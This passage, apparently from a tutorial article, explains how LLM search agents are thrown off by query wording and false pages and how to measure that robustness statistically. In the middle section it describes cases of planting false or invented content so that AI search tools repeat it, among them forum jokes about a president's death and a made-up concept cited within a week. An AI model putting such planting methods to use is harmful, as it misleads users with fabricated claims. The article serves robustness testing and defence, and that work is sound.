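# How search agents are thrown off by query wording and misleading evidence, and whether search goals and self-checks help

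## How a search agent works and where it can be misled

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by querying a search tool, reading the results, and querying again until it has enough to answer. Developers build search agents because a language model alone has only what it learned in training, which stops at a certain date and which it can recall incorrectly. Search adds current text that a reader can check. It also makes the answer depend on things outside the model, such as how a search engine ranks pages for a particular wording and whether those pages are accurate. A robust agent still gives the right answer when the wording changes slightly or an inaccurate page appears in the results.

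Many agents fall short of that. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) argue that the search environment amplifies a language model's inherent randomness, so a small slip in a query can lead to a wrong answer. They propose an agent that states a goal for each search and checks the results against it.

### The loop

Take an invented example: "When was the university founded where Alan Turing took his doctorate?" A run might go like this.

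1. The user question enters the model's context, the running text that the model reads at every step.
2. The model writes out some reasoning: it needs the university first and the founding date after that.
3. It writes a search query, say *Alan Turing doctorate university*.
4. The search tool returns a ranked list of documents, and the software around the model pastes the top few into the context.
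5. With the longer context in front of it, the model picks out Princeton and writes a second query, *Princeton University founded*.
6. New results arrive, and the model writes its answer, 1746.

A run's trajectory is its full sequence of reasoning, queries, results and answer. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) records many trajectories from two openly released agents, Search-R1 and AutoRefine, and describes how they work. The model wraps its query in a search tag. The software detects the tag, calls the search tool and inserts the documents between another pair of tags, and the model continues writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good final answers, has taught it when to search and what to search for. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or an error occurs. Developers usually also cap the number of searches. RE-Searcher's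 instructions, for example, allow up to five.

The older approach, basic retrieval-augmented generation, sends a single query (often just the user's question) and gives the results to the model, which then answers. This works well when one page holds the answer. It works badly for the Turing question, because the founding date is on a page about Princeton and the question doesn't mention Princeton. Searching in a loop gives an agent the chance to fix a poor search, but it also lets a bad result distort later queries, which can't happen when a system retrieves only once.

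An agent that can search does not always do so. It may answer from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, and many models could answer the Turing question that way. Pezzuti and colleagues tested two sizes of Search-R1, both built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on 7,405 questions. With a plain keyword search tool, the version with 7 billion parameters made about 21,700 search calls, while the version with 3 billion made 284, or roughly one for every 26 questions. An agent like the smaller one would look very steady in a test that tampers with search results, because it hardly ever sees any. Anyone running such a test should count the searches before interpreting the score.

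### Search tools, scores and question sets

Keyword retrieval ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The standard formula for this is BM25. Embedding retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into a list of numbers (a vector) and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

Keyword and embedding tools respond differently to a changed word. If *PhD* replaces *doctorate* in a query, a keyword tool loses every match on *doctorate* and gains matches on *PhD*. An embedding tool places the two words close together, so the change affects it less, but the query's vector still shifts, which can change the order of the results.

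Small changes in the order of search results matter because the agent reads only the top of the list. Pezzuti and colleagues passed their agents three documents per search and cut each to 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a document slipped from third place to fourth, the agent did not see it in that search.

Most of the experiments on these agents score answers by exact match. An answer scores 1 if it equals the reference answer after normalisation, which removes differences such as capital letters and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. The measure is easy to compute but strict. "In 1746" can score 0 against a reference of "1746", so some answers marked wrong are correct but contain extra words.

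Testers also need questions that force an agent to search more than once. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. 2WikiMultiHopQA has questions of the same type, built from Wikipedia text and a database of structured facts. BrowseComp-Plus pairs much harder questions with a fixed collection of documents, so every agent searches the same material and the tester knows which documents hold the evidence.

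### Three places where a change can enter

Pezzuti and colleagues distinguish the initial question (*q*₀), each query the agent writes (*q*) and the ranked list of results for that query (*R*). A tester can alter any of these, and they can also change in ordinary use.

| Where the change enters | Example | What still lies between the change and the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User question | "earned his PhD" in place of "took his doctorate" | The model's reading of the question, its own query, the ranking, its reading of the results |
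| Search query | *Alan Turing university* in place of *Alan Turing doctorate university* | The ranking, the model's reading of the results |
| Returned evidence | A page that gives Manchester as the university of his doctorate | The model's reading of the results |

These are three different tests, as the right-hand column shows. When a tester rewords the user question, the model can undo the change before any search takes place by writing the same query for both wordings. An agent could pass that test every time and still go wrong when a word is dropped from the query itself, because the altered query goes straight to the search tool. The agent's query also tends to differ from the question. In the runs of the larger Search-R1 model on HotpotQA with keyword search, the queries were roughly half as long as the questions (8.3 against 15.7 on average), so the model had already dropped or rewritten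 much of the wording.

A test that varies query wording measures the search tool as well as the agent. If the tool handles poor wording well, the results barely change and the agent has nothing to overcome. Planting a false page removes the effect of ranking, so the test measures only how the model treats a claim it has read. An agent that writes careful queries and recovers well from clumsy ones may still copy the first confidently stated false claim it reads.

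The correct behaviour also depends on the type of problem. When only the wording of the question changes, the agent should give the same answer. When a search query is damaged, the agent should notice that the results do not address the question and search again. When a page contains false information, the agent should look for other sources or say that it does not have enough evidence.

This distinction affects how to read claims of robustness. Fu and colleagues write in their abstract of resilience to "noisy or misleading external signals". In the experiment behind that phrase, they had another model add, remove or replace one word in the agent's first query. The experiment tested damaged queries and included no false pages, so an agent's success in it is weak evidence about how the same agent would handle false pages.

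False pages reach deployed products. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing Futurism, reports in *Un program cu Inteligență Artificială a anunțat că Donald Trump și JD* that the answer included sections on the date and circumstances of the death. It also claimed that Vice President JD Vance had died shortly before Trump, and wrongly listed ABC News as a source. The feature had apparently drawn on comments by people who were joking or knowingly spreading a falsehood. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* for the Swiss news site Watson, states more firmly that Reddit users planted the story to draw attention to the failings of AI.

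One plausible reason that forum jokes won out over the mass of reporting on a living president is that hardly any honest page discusses Trump and rabies together, so a query that joins the two will match mostly the jokes. A later experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept, which had no honest pages to compete with, on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, while the researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed to get through. So the DuckDuckGo case shows that the problem occurs in practice, but it doesn't show that any planted page will work.

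### How an early difference grows

An agent can reach a wrong answer even when every page it reads is accurate. Suppose that in the Turing example the model leaves *doctorate* out of its first query and searches for *Alan Turing university*. The top results may well be accurate pages about Cambridge, where Turing took his first degree. The model then searches for *University of Cambridge founded*, gets good results, and answers 1209, which is the founding date of the wrong university.

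The algorithm that Fu and colleagues set out makes the mechanism easy to trace. Write *C*₀ for the context at the start, which holds only the user question. The model writes a query *q*₁ from *C*₀, the search tool returns results *R*₁, and the software adds them to the context:

*C*₁ = *C*₀ ∪ {*R*₁}

The model then writes *q*₂ from *C*₁, and so on. Two runs that begin with the same question but differ in *q*₁ will usually get different results, so after one round the model is writing each query from a different context. Each update only adds to the context. Even in RE-Searcher, results that the agent has judged unsuitable stay there while it writes the next query.

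A small difference early in a search can lead to a large one by the end. Replacing a word with a synonym barely changes a query, but because documents are ranked and only the top few are kept, the agent may get a different set of pages. Fu and colleagues found that changing a single word often had this effect. The wording can also vary without anyone changing it, because language models normally pick each word partly at random. Given the same question twice, the same agent may include *doctorate* in one query and leave it out of the other.

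If a question needs three searches, and each has a 90% chance of finding what it should, independently of the others, then all three succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. In a real loop the searches are not independent. A failed search makes the next query worse, which lowers the figure. *WebSeer*, a paper on training agents for longer searches, lists this build-up of errors over repeated interactions among the limits of existing methods. But the agent may also see that a result is useless and try again, which raises the figure. Fu and colleagues note that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could often recover from misleading results where smaller models did not. Whether an early error grows or gets corrected depends on what the model does after a bad search, which is where a stated goal and a check are supposed to help.

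Their opening illustration shows a search agent failing and succeeding on the same question. In two separate runs, the agent wrote different sets of search keywords, both reasonable readings of the question. In one run, the keywords returned nothing useful, and the agent refined them and searched again but never found the answer. In the other, the first search turned up the word "plankton", and the agent used it to find the answer in its second search.

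Fu and colleagues describe a search path as a sample from a graph of keywords, in which each search uncovers words that the agent can use in the next one. Some words lead to the answer, while others lead far from it. The key word in this example was "plankton". Refining the keywords could not help the agent in the failed run because they came from the wrong part of the graph. It needed to recognise that the results had missed their target and start again with different words. An arrow in the figure shows RE-Searcher doing this and crossing from the failing path to the good one.

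The researchers picked this one example to make a point, so it can't show how often runs diverge in this way. Nobody changed the question, the query or the pages between the two runs, yet one failed. If a tester had changed a word before the failed run, that change would have looked like the cause, which is a problem for anyone trying to measure robustness.

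## Separating the effect of a change from ordinary variation

Before blaming a changed word for a wrong answer, a tester needs to know how often the agent's answers change without any deliberate change to the question, the query or the evidence. Runs without such changes are called clean runs. The tester does at least two, using the same questions and settings, and compares the answers. The baseline flip rate is the share of answers that go from right in one clean run to wrong in another. A perturbation, meaning a deliberate and controlled change, has done harm only if it raises the flip rate above this baseline.

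### Questions an agent gets right only some of the time

Fu and colleagues ran this kind of check before they trained RE-Searcher. They built search agents on GPT-4o and on two sizes of Qwen2.5, ran each agent twice on 3,197 questions, and scored the answers by exact match. For *N* questions and *k* runs, let *s*ᵢ be the number of runs in which the agent got question *i* right. Their two measures are then:

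always right = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**{*s*ᵢ = *k*}

random right = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**{1 ≤ *s*ᵢ ≤ *k* − 1}

The bold **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it doesn't, so each formula gives the fraction of questions that meet its condition. A question is "always right" if the agent answered it correctly in every run, and "random right" if the agent answered it correctly in only some runs.

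GPT-4o had a low random-right share. For the Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers had fine-tuned only to write in the required format, the random-right share was close to or higher than the always-right share.

These formulas come from the paper's appendix. Fu and colleagues describe random right differently in a figure caption and in the results, as the share of questions the agent got right at least once, which would include those it always got right. Their numbers fit only the appendix's definition. The larger RE-Searcher has a random-right share of 8.74% but answers about 45% of benchmark questions correctly in a single run, and the share it gets right at least once can't be smaller than the share it gets right in one run.

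With two runs, the baseline flip rate is half the random-right share. If an agent answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, then right-then-wrong and wrong-then-right each have probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the random-right share includes both. So a random-right share of 8.74% implies that about 4.4% of all answers will go from right to wrong on a rerun.

The consequence is more serious for the Qwen2.5 agents. If an agent's always-right and random-right shares are both 20%, its accuracy in one run is about 30%, which is the 20% it always gets plus half of the 20% it sometimes gets. On the next run, 10 of those 30 percentage points turn wrong. A tester who damaged this agent's queries and saw a third of its right answers turn wrong would not have found an effect, because the same share turns wrong when the queries are left alone.

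Halving works only for two runs. With more runs, an unsteady question has more chances to produce a mixed record, so the random-right share grows even though the agent hasn't changed. Shares from two runs and from ten runs are therefore not comparable. To get the flip rate from *k* runs, a tester can average over every ordered pair of runs, which gives

baseline flip rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ(*k* − *s*ᵢ) / [*k*(*k* − 1)]

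For *k* = 2, a question that the agent got right once contributes ½, which is the halving rule again.

### A worked example

Take an invented agent and 1,000 questions. It always answers 400 of them correctly, never answers 500, and has an even chance on the remaining 100. On average, two clean runs come out like this:

| Type of question | Number | Right in both runs | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong in both |
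| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answered | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answered half the time | 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Never answered | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 425 | 25 | 25 | 525 |

The agent answers 450 of the 1,000 questions correctly (45%) in each run. Even though nothing changed between runs, 25 answers go from right to wrong, which is 2.5% of all questions and 5.6% of the 450 that the agent first answered correctly.

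Now suppose the tester changes a word in every query and counts 45 answers that were right in the clean run and wrong in the perturbed one. About 25 of these would have flipped anyway, so the excess is about 20, or 4.4% of the agent's right answers. Without the second clean run, the tester would have reported that the change broke 10% of them.

The baseline count varies too. Each of the 100 uncertain questions has a one in four chance of going from right to wrong, so the count has a standard deviation of about 4.3 and will usually fall between 17 and 33. A perturbed run with 30 flips would therefore be no evidence of harm, but one with 45 would be hard to explain by chance.

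The same problem appears when testers keep only the questions that the agent answered correctly in the clean run and measure how many it still answers correctly after the change. They drop the other questions because a change can't break an answer that is already wrong. In this example, the remaining set includes 50 uncertain questions that the agent happened to get right once, and it will get half of those wrong in a rerun even without the change. That rerun would score 94.4%, so the tester should compare the perturbed score with 94.4%, not 100%.

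Testers should also count answers that go from wrong to right, because a changed word sometimes improves a query and some answers become right by chance. If the perturbed run turns 45 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right, accuracy drops by 20 questions, from 45% to 43%. If it turns 45 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same, but the agent has become much less consistent, because 90 answers changed and two clean runs would differ on only about 50. Counting only the 45 losses would make these two results look identical.

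A tester can't work out the baseline from accuracy alone. Another agent might have a 45% chance of answering each of the 1,000 questions correctly. Its accuracy would also be about 45%, but around 248 answers would go from right to wrong on a rerun, ten times as many. The tester has to measure the baseline for each agent, on the questions used in the test.

### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation between runs comes from the partly random way a language model picks each word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, lists this along with several other sources. The company that serves the model may process a request alongside different requests each time, which can slightly alter the arithmetic, or it may switch to a new version of the model. The software around the model may retry after a timeout in one run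 and not in another. The search tool may return different pages.

A tester can remove some of this variation by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws. But as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed can't keep a web page from changing or prevent a timeout. Testers also commonly set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each draw, to zero so that the model always takes the most probable token, but this doesn't guarantee identical runs either.

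Ordinary variation can be large even at temperature zero. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) compared a coding agent with and without a diagnostic tool on web development projects at that setting. The tool was active for only some categories of project. In the other categories the two setups should have performed alike, yet with the tool the success rate fell from 38% to 17% on full-stack projects and rose from 45% to 60% on a small miscellaneous group. Across all the categories where the tool was inactive, the success rate fell by 3.2 points, more than the 2.7 points it gained where the tool was active.

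Part of the reason is that each project was a chain of 20 tasks, and the agent had to stop at the first task it failed twice. An early failure could therefore keep it from attempting up to 19 later tasks. Search agents have a milder version of this problem because a poor first query affects the queries that follow.

Live search engines change their index and ranking without notice, so the same query can return different pages a week later, whatever the agent's settings. This makes it risky to do all the clean runs first and all the perturbed runs a few days later. Outages can also distort the comparison. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a research agent that searched Google through a paid service called Serper. They accidentally ran out of credit, and the search tool returned only errors for part of the training. In a robustness test, an outage like this would lower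 the scores of whichever condition was running at the time.

Drift in search results may have little effect on a final score. *Evaluating Elements of Web-based Data Enrichment for Pseudo-Relevance Feedback Retrieval* (2022) repeats an experiment from about two years earlier that used web search results to train a ranking system. The lists of pages from different days overlapped to varying degrees, but the quality scores changed only slightly. This is weak evidence that drift matters little when testing a search agent, because that system learned from whole sets of results, while an agent may depend on one page being in the top three.

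The surest remedy is a search tool over a fixed collection of documents. For collections that need to grow, *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) describes a system by Staudinger and colleagues that keeps a version of its index for each point in time, so a user can rerun an old query and get the same ranked list. Saving the results of past queries is less useful, because they cover only the queries the agent wrote last time, and it will probably write different ones in a new run.

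If the test has to use a live engine because the agent will use one in practice, the tester should run the clean and perturbed versions of each question close together and in random order, so that drift and outages affect both about equally. Saving every query and returned page also lets someone check afterwards whether the engine changed.

### Ten runs of a working system

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), Gupta, Bhatia and Li measured how much a search agent in everyday use varies from run to run. They ran each of 739 questions ten times through an agent that answers questions about software products from their documentation, keeping the model, documents and settings fixed. They knew one page that held the answer to each question, and counted a run as successful if the agent retrieved that page.

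| How success is counted | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Found the page in at least one of ten runs | 69.4% |
| Average over all 7,390 runs | 61.5% |
| Found the page in all ten runs | 50.9% |

The gap of 18.5 percentage points between the top and bottom rows is the random-right share for ten runs, applied to finding a page instead of giving an answer. It overstates the change between any two runs. The three published figures imply that between about 2% and 5% of questions go from found to not found when the agent runs again. That range is the one to use when comparing one clean run with one perturbed run, while the 50.9% is more relevant to a company that needs the agent to find the page every time.

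Gupta and colleagues also compared every pair of runs on the same question, using a language model to judge whether the two answers meant the same thing. The answers differed in meaning in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total. For each of those pairs, the researchers found the first step at which the two runs differed. In 43.9% of cases that step was a search, and in 20.1% the first difference was just the number of searches the agent sent at once in the first round. When a user asked about admin and usage reporting, for example, one run opened with four searches and another with three.

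The result fits the account that early differences grow along the search path, but the first difference between two runs is not necessarily the cause of the different answers, and the percentages depend on the similarity thresholds the researchers chose. In 18.0% of the pairs, the searches matched and only the final text differed. Of these pairs, 185 contained contradictory facts. For example, when asked what a development sandbox is, the agent wrote in one run that users cannot reset production sandboxes and in another that they can, with caution.

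Answers that agreed in meaning often differed in wording, so a tester who compares the text of two answers will count many flips that aren't real. It is safer to score each answer against the reference and then compare the scores. The study has a similar weakness, since an agent can answer correctly from a page other than the one the researchers had in mind. It also covers only one system, so its percentages may not apply to others.

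### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is a standard measure in psychology and medicine of whether repeated measurements agree. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it for agents. The ICC divides the variance in an agent's scores into between-question variance (σ²_b), which arises because some questions are harder than others, and within-question variance (σ²_w), which arises because the agent does not always give the same answer to the same question.

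ICC = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w)

If the agent always gets the same questions right and the same ones wrong, the within-question variance is zero and the ICC is 1. The ICC is 0 if every question is equally hard and outcomes differ only by chance. Mustahsan and colleagues follow a convention from medical research, treating 0.75 or more as good reliability, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, and anything lower as poor.

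The ICC has a simple link to the baseline flip rate. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the variance within a question is *p*(1 − *p*), the same expression as the chance of right-then-wrong. The average within-question variance is therefore the baseline flip rate. The total variance depends only on the accuracy *a*, and equals *a*(1 − *a*), so

baseline flip rate = (1 − ICC) × *a*(1 − *a*)

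The agent in the worked example has an accuracy of 0.45 and an ICC of about 0.90, which gives back the 2.5%.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran several models 64 times per question, with another language model marking the answers. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires finding and combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 with web search was right 77% of the time and had an ICC of 0.50. GPT-4o with web search was right 64% of the time and had an ICC of 0.74. By the formula above, about 9% of all GPT-5's answers would go from right to wrong on a rerun, against about 6% of GPT-4o's. The more accurate model was the less steady one. (Both models are old by now, but the arithmetic works for any agent.)

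The ICC can mislead when two agents differ a lot in accuracy. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues read this as a large gain in consistency, but the baseline flip rate across all questions rises from about 4% to about 9%. GPT-4o flips less because it has so few right answers to lose. On a rerun it would lose about two thirds of them, compared with about a fifth for GPT-5. The flip rate is the right measure for subtracting ordinary flips from a perturbation result. The ICC is more useful for describing how reliably a single run shows which questions an agent can answer.

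It also needs more runs. On that GAIA level, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 after two runs to 0.30 after 64, because an average over two runs still contains a lot of luck, which the calculation wrongly counts as differences in difficulty. Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. The average flip rate from two runs does not have this bias, but it is imprecise when there are few questions.

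### Comparing the same questions with and without the change

A perturbation test should use the same questions in both conditions and compare the results question by question, which is called pairing. In the worked example, a perturbed run with 45 losses and 25 gains lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. If the tester had used two different sets of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval around that difference would be about ±4.4 points, because one set might have been harder. With pairing, the 930 questions whose result didn't change cancel out, and the interval narrows to about ±1.6 points.

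McNemar's test uses only the questions that changed. With *L* losses and *G* gains, it computes

χ² = (|*L* − *G*| − 1)² / (*L* + *G*)

For 45 losses and 25 gains, this is 19² / 70, or 5.2. If losses and gains were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the drop is statistically significant. With only 500 questions, half as many, 22 losses and 12 gains give 2.4, which is not significant even though the drop is the same size. McNemar's test measures only the net change, so a run with 45 losses and 45 gains would show no effect. The tester should therefore also compare the total number of flips with the total between two clean runs.

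To get a confidence interval when there are several runs per question, a tester can resample whole questions, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take all its clean and perturbed runs together.
3. Compute the difference between the two conditions.
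4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping all the runs of a question together matters because they aren't independent evidence. A tester learns much less about other questions from ten runs on each of 50 questions than from single runs on 500. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that treats all runs as independent. For the 3,200 runs of GPT-5 on FRAMES, it would give an interval of about ±1.5 points. Their results table gives ±8.5 points, about what one gets by treating the 50 questions as the sample. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about questions in general. If the questions come in groups, such as several rewordings of one original, the tester should resample the groups.

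The same reasoning settles how to spend a limited budget. With *n* questions and *T* runs of each, the variance of the accuracy estimate is

σ²_b / *n* + σ²_w / (*nT*)

The second term depends only on the total number of runs, *nT*, so for a given total the only way to reduce the variance is to use more questions. For a total of 400 runs, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each. For a perturbation test, this suggests using as many questions as possible, with two clean runs and one perturbed run of each. The second clean run is essential because it provides the baseline for ordinary variation.

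The number of questions a test needs depends on the size of the effect. Let *l* and *g* be the shares of all questions that the tester expects to be lost and gained. As a rough rule, an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% level requires about 7.8 × (*l* + *g*) / (*l* − *g*)² questions. The drop in the worked example, with 4.5% lost and 2.5% gained, would require about 1,400 questions, while a five-point drop, with 7.5% lost and 2.5% gained, would require about 300. A test with 50 questions can detect only very large effects.

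Reports also differ in whether they give absolute or relative losses. A fall from 45% to 43% is an absolute loss of 2 percentage points and a relative loss of 4.4%. Relative loss allows a fairer comparison between a strong agent and a weak one, which has less to lose, but it becomes unstable when the clean score is low. A good report gives the clean score, the perturbed score and the number of questions, so readers can calculate either figure.

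Testers should decide in advance how to score runs that crash or time out, and whether "I don't know" counts as wrong. Mustahsan and colleagues marked failed runs as incorrect. Excluding such runs can hide a perturbation's effect if the perturbation makes the agent time out more often.

### A matched test of ten models

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to build the pairs in *AgentPerturb*. They tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, all with the same surrounding software. The tasks came from two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks across several software applications, graded pass or fail. Neither is mainly a search benchmark, so people testing search agents can learn more from the study's design than from its percentages.

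For each task, Xu and colleagues made twelve altered versions, each differing from the original by a single edit. They edited the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the context carried over from earlier, or the description of the tools. Each edit removed something, added something irrelevant, or made something incorrect.

A language model proposed the edits, and a second one checked that each edit changed only one target, that the goal stayed the same, and that the task still ran and could still be completed. If any check failed, the researchers discarded the version and generated another. When an edit removed information that the task required, the agent could still succeed by asking a simulated user, who would supply it.

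Testers of search agents should also check that each altered task is still solvable. If a tester deletes the only word that identifies the person in a question, a wrong answer doesn't show that the agent is weak, because no agent could have known whom the question was about. A language model can do this check, as it did for Xu and colleagues, but it can be wrong, so a person should read a sample of the altered versions.

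Every model lost performance on both benchmarks. The table gives the averages and five of the ten models.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean to perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean to perturbed | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 to 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 to 29.7 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 to 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 to 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 to 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 to 21.4 | 23.6% |
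| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 to 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 to 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 to 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 to 7.1 | 40.8% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 to 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 to 18.4 | 26.4% |

The models lost a larger share of their clean score on Toolathlon but more points on APEX-Agents (15.3 against 6.6), so which benchmark shows the larger loss depends on the measure. The relative loss also depends on how it is averaged. The 26.4% figure compares the average clean score with the average perturbed score. Averaging the ten models' own relative losses gives 29.9%, because models with low clean scores tended to lose a larger share.

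Xu and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only ten models. The two DeepSeek models score one point apart on that index, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% and the other 46.6%. A high score on general benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that an agent will cope with a particular kind of disturbance.

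Success rates also missed some of the effect of perturbations. Xu and colleagues counted the tokens used in each run of one model, Hunyuan-3-High. After a perturbation, successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, and successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median token use of successful runs barely changed, so a small number of very long runs account for the increase. A search agent could similarly maintain its success rate but need many more searches to reach the right answer. Testers should record the number of searches and tokens used, and report both the mean and the median.

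The researchers then read the full record of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task but failed on the altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. It briefly expressed doubt in two, and in one it clearly stated a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered its instructions or data. In 13 of the runs, the first visible error was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later steps.

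The audit is useful evidence about how failures unfold, but all 30 runs it covered were failures, so it can't show whether agents that voice doubt recover more often. Xu and colleagues also ran each version of each task only once, so they have no baseline flip rate, and some of the 30 may be ordinary flips unrelated to the edit.

The published figures allow a rough check on Toolathlon, where 20 of the 30 failures occurred. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed seven of the 25 clean tasks (28%). It failed 20 of the 84 altered versions of those seven tasks and passed about 64. Its overall pass rate on the 300 altered versions was 21.4%, which is also about 64, so it passed almost none of the 216 altered versions of the 18 tasks it had failed when clean. If luck had decided many of its results, some of those 216 runs should have succeeded. Ordinary variation probably changed few of this model's results on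 these tasks, although a second clean run would have been a far better test.

The small number of tasks is a larger problem. Each benchmark contributed only 25, and the twelve versions of each task are not independent of each other. The 25 Toolathlon tasks were those, out of 79, for which the researchers could finish every run within their computing budget, so they may differ from the rest. Qwen3.8-Max's relative loss of 40.8% is based on three successes in the clean run. With one more clean success the loss would have been 56%, and with one fewer it would have been 11%. GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0% is odd, since a single run of 25 pass-or-fail tasks can only give multiples of 4%. The average losses are more reliable than any single model's figure, and the ranking of the ten models could easily change in a second run.

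## Testing small changes in wording

Once a tester has measured the baseline flip rate, the easiest thing to change is a word. The test has five steps.

1. Choose the text to edit, either the user question or a query that the agent has written.
2. Choose a kind of edit, such as a synonym, a dropped word or a typing error, and apply it by a fixed rule.
3. Check that the edited text still asks for the same thing.
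4. Record how the search results changed.
5. Let the agent finish, and record whether the answer changed.

The fourth step takes little compute because it doesn't use the language model. The tester takes queries from the logs of clean runs, edits them, and sends both versions to the search tool. The same query normally returns the same list every time if the collection of documents is fixed, so any difference between the two lists comes from the edit. The fifth step does use the model, so the tester has to allow for the baseline flip rate.

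To edit a query in the middle of a run, software intercepts it and sends the edited version to the search tool. The tester has to decide whether the model's context shows the original or edited query above the results. If the model sees its original wording, the poor results look like a fault in the search tool. If it sees the edited wording, it may notice the odd word and correct it. These set-ups can give different scores, so a report should state which one the tester used.

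It also helps to save the run just before the edited query and continue from there several times with each version of the query. Everything before the edit is then identical, which removes part of the ordinary variation between runs.

### Comparing two lists of results

Fu and colleagues carried out the fourth step on queries from their agents' trajectories. They changed one word at a time, by substituting a synonym, adding a keyword or deleting one, and ran the original and edited queries through the search engine that came with Search-R1. An embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turned each set of results into a single vector. The researchers then compared the vector for the original results, *v*, with the vector for the new results, *v*′, by their cosine similarity:

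cos θ = (*v* · *v*′) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*v*′‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Many of the edited queries returned results with a similarity below 0.6, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that one word can change the results drastically.

It is hard to know how bad 0.6 is. Fu and colleagues give no comparison figure, such as the similarity between results for two unrelated queries, or for two equally good queries about the same fact. Cosine similarity also mostly reflects what the pages are about, whereas the agent needs a page that contains the answer. Suppose the agent is looking for the university where Alan Turing took his doctorate, and two different edits change the top three results as follows (the lists are invented):

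| Rank | Original query | After edit A | After edit B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | **Turing's doctorate at Princeton** | Turing's student years at Cambridge | **Turing's doctorate at Princeton** |
| 2 | Turing's student years at Cambridge | Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park | Princeton's graduate school |
| 3 | Turing's family and childhood | Turing's work at Manchester | Alonzo Church, logician |

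After edit A, the page with the answer is gone, but every page is still about Turing, so the cosine similarity would probably stay high. Edit B keeps the answer at the top but brings in two pages about other subjects, which would probably lower the similarity. Cosine similarity would therefore make edit A look milder than edit B, even though edit A is the harmful one.

Document overlap is the share of the original pages that remain in the new list. It is one third for both edits, because each replaced two of the three pages. This is easier to interpret than a cosine of 0.6, but it doesn't show whether the change matters, so the tester should also record whether the list contains a page that supports the answer. In HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the tester knows which documents hold the evidence and can check this automatically. Any other page that supports the answer should count too. For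 example, the page on Alonzo Church may well mention that he supervised Turing's doctorate at Princeton.

The cosine similarity can also fall when the agent has lost no information. By default, the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 drops everything after the first 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 words, while RE-Searcher's set-up allowed up to 2,000 tokens of retrieved text. Fu and colleagues don't state whether they joined the documents before encoding them or encoded each one and averaged the vectors. If they joined them, each vector may represent only the first document or two. Swapping the first and third results would then lower the similarity, even though the agent reads the same three pages. Testers can avoid this by encoding each document separately and averaging the vectors, but they still need to check that each document fits within the model's limit.

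Recording both the search results and the answer helps locate a fault. If the right page was in the results and the agent still answered wrongly, the search tool worked and the fault came later. If the page was missing and the agent answered correctly, it either found the answer in a later search or had the answer from training.

### Rewording the user's question

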